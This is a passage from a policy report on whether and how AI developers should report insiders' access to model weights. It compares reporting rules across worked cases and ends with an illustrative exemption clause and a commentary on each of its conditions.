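The error rate does not affect full reporting, the scope exemption or the harm threshold in this example. Under log and totals, it changes only how many events the developer counts as malicious.

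The authority would have trouble noticing that the reviewer had become worse. Between the best and worst rows, missed events rise from none to eight, but reports fall only from 59 to 51, which an official might attribute to a year with fewer events.

These figures assume that the conditions catch none of the malicious events that the reviewer misjudges. In practice, the conditions can catch some of them, because the developer must report an event if the records show that the insider kept a copy, even if the reviewer is sure that the insider meant well. At a 20% error rate, if the records show a copy in half of the misjudged events, the developer misses one malicious event instead of two. The improvement would probably be smaller, because an insider who takes care to seem honest may also take care to hide a copy.

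The reviewer could also judge honest mistakes to be malicious. If he did so for 10% of the 441 exempt ones, the developer would send about 44 unnecessary reports but miss no additional incidents. An unnecessary report takes a few hours, while a missed theft can give a stranger permanent access to a dangerous model, so he should report when in doubt.

Full reporting has a different weakness, because the developer decides what is in scope. Suppose it rewrites its work assignments so broadly that half of the 500 events fall within scope. It would then send 250 reports, and if the malicious events were spread evenly, five would no longer be reportable. Under the scope exemption, those five would still be reportable in principle, but the developer would have to find them among 24,750 accesses that its reviewer doesn't examine.

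### The rules applied to five cases

The next table covers three real cases and two invented ones. It treats the material in each as if it were model weights, although no real case is known to have involved secret weights. The real cases are Linwei Ding's theft at Google, the email Jasmine Wang says she opened by mistake at OpenAI, and Microsoft's storage link. In the first invented case, an evaluator keeps a copy on her laptop after her contract ends so that she can defend her findings. In the second, an engineer who suspects a concealed theft opens files outside her assignment and takes what she finds to a regulator.

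| Case | Full reporting | Scope exemption | Conditional exemption | Log and totals | Harm threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft by an authorized engineer | Report | Report | Report | Count | No report |
| Email opened by mistake | Report | Report | No report, if she kept nothing and the developer logged it in time | Count | No report |
| Public storage link | Report | Report | Report, unless complete records show that no outsider got in | Count | No report |
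| Evaluator who keeps a copy | Report | Report | Report | Count | No report |
| Employee who takes evidence to a regulator | Report | Report | Report | Count | No report |

The harm threshold produces no report in any of these cases, because none is known to have led to a death or injury. The log-and-totals rule does little better for the theft, since a file stolen in early January would add one to a total that the authority receives in April. Delaney and colleagues partly avoid this delay in their own scheme. If a serious and unforeseen security incident undermines the developer's argument that a model is safe to use, they want an updated argument within 14 days.

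The conditional exemption would have worked better for Ding's theft than one based on good faith alone, because it wouldn't have depended on whether Google believed his explanation. He had moved files to a personal account, and his signed statement couldn't prove that no copy remained.

The conditional exemption clearly removes a report only in the email case, and even there the result depends on Wang's account being complete.

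The evaluator may be honest, but her laptop is easier to steal or hack than the developer's servers. A report would let the authority check that she deletes the copy. But the developer may not find out that she has a copy, in which case none of the five rules would help.

Three of the rules require a report about the engineer who went to the regulator. The conditional exemption doesn't help her because she opened the files on purpose. Requiring the report but leaving out her name is better than exempting her access.

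### Report volume and the value of patterns

Gailmard, Spence and colleagues argue in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (2025) that overly broad or ambiguous requirements can discourage people from taking part or overwhelm the system with poor data. They recommend limiting mandatory reports at first to narrowly defined, severe events and collecting the rest through voluntary reports. Full reporting fits this advice poorly because 98% of the reports in the example are about honest mistakes.

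Others want a much broader duty. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) have proposed mandatory reporting of all incidents and near misses, regardless of severity, according to Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*. CSET has also proposed voluntary and citizen reporting alongside mandatory reporting. One argument for a broad duty, as Sidhu and colleagues describe it, is that some harms look insignificant individually but become severe in aggregate. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assesses official reporting arrangements partly on whether they explicitly cover near misses.

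The strength of the volume objection depends partly on the number of companies. Ten developers like the hypothetical one would send 5,000 reports a year under full reporting, or 20 each working day. A properly staffed office could read that many, but 4,900 of them would be about honest mistakes. The conditional exemption would reduce the total to 570.

The authority would not see patterns among the exempt mistakes, but totals broken down by cause could show some of them. If 200 of a developer's exempt mistakes came from one faulty permission setting, a quarterly table would show it, and the authority could warn other developers. Totals would not show that three companies had dismissed contractors from the same staffing agency, unless someone had recorded the agency as a category. The authority would therefore need the power to request the log entries behind any total that looked odd.

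### Fear of reporting and the risk of concealment

A duty to report can also give people a reason to hide what they know. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed reporting systems in nine US industries, including nuclear power, aviation and healthcare. They found that few systems try both to learn from incidents and to hold companies accountable for them, because the two goals often require opposite designs. For example, a company that expects a fine is less likely to report voluntarily. They suggest that each goal may need its own system. Their study leaves out security incidents and whistleblowing, so it applies to insider access only by analogy.

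After the Hugging Face breach, Timothy Laseter, who teaches operations strategy at the University of Virginia, said the worst outcome would be companies hiding vulnerabilities for fear of automatic punishment or unwarranted shutdowns (Buie-Moltz, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*, 2026). *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests liability protections or regulatory "good faith" credits for companies that disclose near misses.

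These proposals are about companies, but an exemption for insiders also affects what individuals do. An engineer who opens the wrong folder is more likely to worry about her job, or about having her name in a government file, than about her employer's fine. Suppose that half of the 490 honest mistakes in the example are discovered only if the person admits them, and that full reporting scares 40% of those people out of doing so. The developer would then never learn of 98 mistakes. Full reporting would prevent few confessions from thieves, because they seldom confess under any rule.

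Developers rely on people to notice problems. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. But most of those people were presumably reporting faults in a service, which takes less courage than admitting one's own mistake.

An exemption isn't the only way to reduce this fear. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on incident reporting for AI agents, cites the EU's aviation rules, which make some reports mandatory but require authorities to remove identifying details. The rules also follow the principle of "just culture", under which people aren't punished for honest mistakes but can be for gross negligence or deliberate violations. The paper concludes that a duty to report is compatible with lenient treatment of the person who reports. Chris Parker, a colleague of Laseter's, told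 Buie-Moltz that product recalls are another useful model because they combine incentives to disclose a defect with credible consequences for companies that don't act.

Individuals can therefore be treated leniently even if the developer reports the event to the authority. The best argument for the conditional exemption is that it saves time on reports of little value. The argument that it reduces fear is weaker, because a rule that kept names out of reports and barred the use of reports against honest staff could remove much of that fear too.

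A legal duty to report also doesn't guarantee that reports arrive. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes some evidence of low compliance even where reporting is mandatory, as with adverse reactions to vaccines. The 500 reports in the example are an upper limit for this reason too.

A badly designed reporting duty can also reward a company for not looking for problems. Arnold and Llerena give the example of a duty that applies only when a company carries out a risk assessment. Unless the law also sets minimum requirements for the assessment, the company has an incentive to skip it or do it less rigorously. Full reporting similarly discourages a developer from keeping access logs, because without them it finds little out-of-scope access and so has little to report. The conditional exemption partly reverses this incentive if the developer can claim it only with good records,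 but only for events it knows about. Any of these rules would therefore need a separate duty to keep logs.

### The developer as judge of its own staff

Under the conditional exemption, the developer decides whether its own employee made an honest mistake, and it benefits if the answer is yes. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues argue that outsiders are right to be sceptical of AI companies "checking their own homework", given how that has gone in other industries. They propose that independent auditors with deep but secure access to non-public information verify a company's claims about safety and security.

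The developer still has to make the first decision. It knows what the engineer was working on and can question her the same afternoon, whereas an official who receives a two-page notice can't easily do either. Auditors can then check a sample of the decisions. In the example, the developer exempts 443 events, two of them malicious. An auditor who examines 50 at random has a 21% chance of drawing at least one of the two, and one who examines half has a 75% chance. These figures assume she recognizes malice when she sees it. She would waste less effort than with random sampling if she started with the events that involved the most dangerous models or the largest transfers.

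Audits have limits that legislators should consider. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance and consider the top two not yet feasible. Auditors can rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level. For now, an auditor could find careless or inconsistent decisions but could not be sure that the developer had shown her a genuine log. If she visited once a year, she also might not discover a theft until many months after the reviewer had dismissed it. She would be more useful for correcting the reviewer's habits than for catching a particular thief in time.

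An auditor could also measure the reviewer's error rate directly. She could stage 20 thefts, mix their records with real ones and count how many of the staged thefts he labelled as mistakes. If he mislabelled four, her estimate would be 20%, though with so few tests the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 44%. The authority would still learn more from this rough estimate than from the number of reports.

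None of this works unless the auditor is independent. If the developer chooses and pays her, she has some reason to accept its version of events. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosure of financial ties, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies.

### Sensitive reports and confidential handling

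A report about an insider can expose her identity and the developer's defences. Delaney and colleagues warn that details of how a company vets its staff, controls access and monitors use could help a malicious insider. They recommend sending these details to regulators in a separate confidential annex, and note that, for the same reason, companies rarely publish penetration test results. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* also accepts that reports may stay confidential to the government to protect proprietary information.

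Fear of losing secrets can also reduce reporting. *Beyond Predictable Paths* cites the lack of verification under the Biological Weapons Convention as an example of intellectual property concerns having this effect. It suggests that standard reports use categories instead of free text, each broad enough to include a sufficient number of reports. The developer might then select "evaluator", "wrong model" and "no copy made" without describing the model or the test.

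Removing names protects people less well in AI than in aviation. There are thousands of pilots, but only a few companies train the most capable models. If those companies followed RAND's proposed limits, at most 170 people at each would have special access to the model weights. Colleagues could probably identify an evaluator from the company, the month and the type of mistake, so she would need legal protection against punishment based on the report as well as anonymity.

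Too much secrecy would defeat the purpose of reporting. Arnold and Llerena argue that information is worth collecting only if it reaches people who can assess and act on it, and they criticize state laws that restrict what a state may share from developers' assessments of internal use. A state office that learns of a stolen model can do little if it may not tell the federal agencies that could look for the thief. These concerns justify limits on who can read a report and how they can use it, but they are a poor reason to exempt an event from reporting, because the details can stay confidential even when the event is reported.

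### A sample clause for the conditional exemption

The clause below is an illustration written for this report and doesn't come from any law or bill. It assumes that the law otherwise requires insider access to weights to be reported within 72 hours of discovery.

> **Good-faith access by insiders (illustration)**
>
> (1) A developer need not report an insider's access to model weights if the insider acted in good faith and within the task and permissions that the developer had assigned and recorded beforehand.
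>
> (2) A developer need not report an insider's access outside that task or those permissions if the developer proves that:
>
> (a) the insider accessed the weights by honest mistake;
>
> (b) nobody altered the weights as a result, no copy of any part of them remained outside the systems approved to hold them, and no unauthorized person kept or could have obtained a copy;
>
> (c) the insider shared nothing learned from the access, except with the developer or, as the law allows, with a public authority or a lawyer; and
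>
> (d) within 72 hours of discovering the access, the developer recorded it and the reasons for applying this exemption in a log that the people involved could not change.
>
> (3) A developer that cannot prove these conditions within 72 hours must send an initial report, marking each statement as known, estimated or unknown. It may withdraw the report if it later proves the conditions.
>
> (4) A report must not name the insider unless the authority asks for the name.
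>
> (5) This exemption does not cover access by outsiders or AI agents, or any other reportable incident that the insider's access revealed.
>
> (6) Every three months, the developer must report how many events it exempted under paragraph (2), by cause. An independent auditor may inspect every entry.

**Access within scope.** Because the rule says "beforehand", a developer cannot widen someone's task after an embarrassing event. The developer has to produce the assignment and the permission setting. After that, the authority should have to prove bad faith, because no company could prove good intentions behind each of 24,500 accesses a year.

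**Honest mistake.** The developer must prove that the access was a mistake, just as a hospital must prove that an exception applies under HIPAA. It might point to two folders with similar names, a visit that lasted 20 seconds and a prompt admission. Showing that a mistake was more likely than not should be enough, since few employers could prove an employee's state of mind with more certainty. The engineer who restores a failed service at three in the morning opens the weights knowingly, so she would not qualify. The developer can avoid having to report access like hers by creating an emergency permission in advance, which would authorize the access and alert a second person whenever someone used it.

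**The no-copy condition** protects the public when the reviewer misjudges someone, so the developer should need records, not just the insider's word. Network records may rule out a working copy, but the clause covers any part of the weights, so the developer would also have to establish what happened to any data that moved. If the records are missing, the developer can't claim the exemption, even if everyone involved is honest. The condition would be much harder to meet for training data, because the files are smaller.

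**Nothing passed on.** An insider can't prove that she has never told anyone what she saw. Her signed statement and the absence of any sign of disclosure in the company's records should be enough, unless the authority has evidence to the contrary. Under the exception for public authorities and lawyers, an employee who accidentally finds evidence of a crime can give it to them without making her own mistake a reportable incident.

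**Prompt record.** The developer must prove when it made the entry, which it can do with a secure log's automatic timestamp. Writing down the reasons within 72 hours makes it harder to invent better ones later. The authority should have to prove any claim that the developer falsified the log, because that is an accusation of deliberate misconduct.

**Initial report.** A developer could not delay its report to wait for an employee's explanation. The labels "known", "estimated" and "unknown" follow a suggestion by Sidhu and colleagues, who also recommend linking the first report to later ones with a reference number. The developer could report that an engineer copied a file, estimate when she did it and mark her motive as unknown.

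**Names.** The authority can ask for the person's name at once if it suspects theft, and the clause does not stop the developer from calling the police. Until either happens, no government file names the evaluator who opened the wrong folder or the engineer who went to the regulator.

**Totals and audit.** The totals would show common causes of mistakes, but they wouldn't expose a lenient reviewer, because two misjudged thefts wouldn't stand out among 441 honest mistakes. The auditor therefore needs access to the individual entries. If the developer can't or won't show her an entry, it has failed to prove that the exemption applied and should have to report the event.
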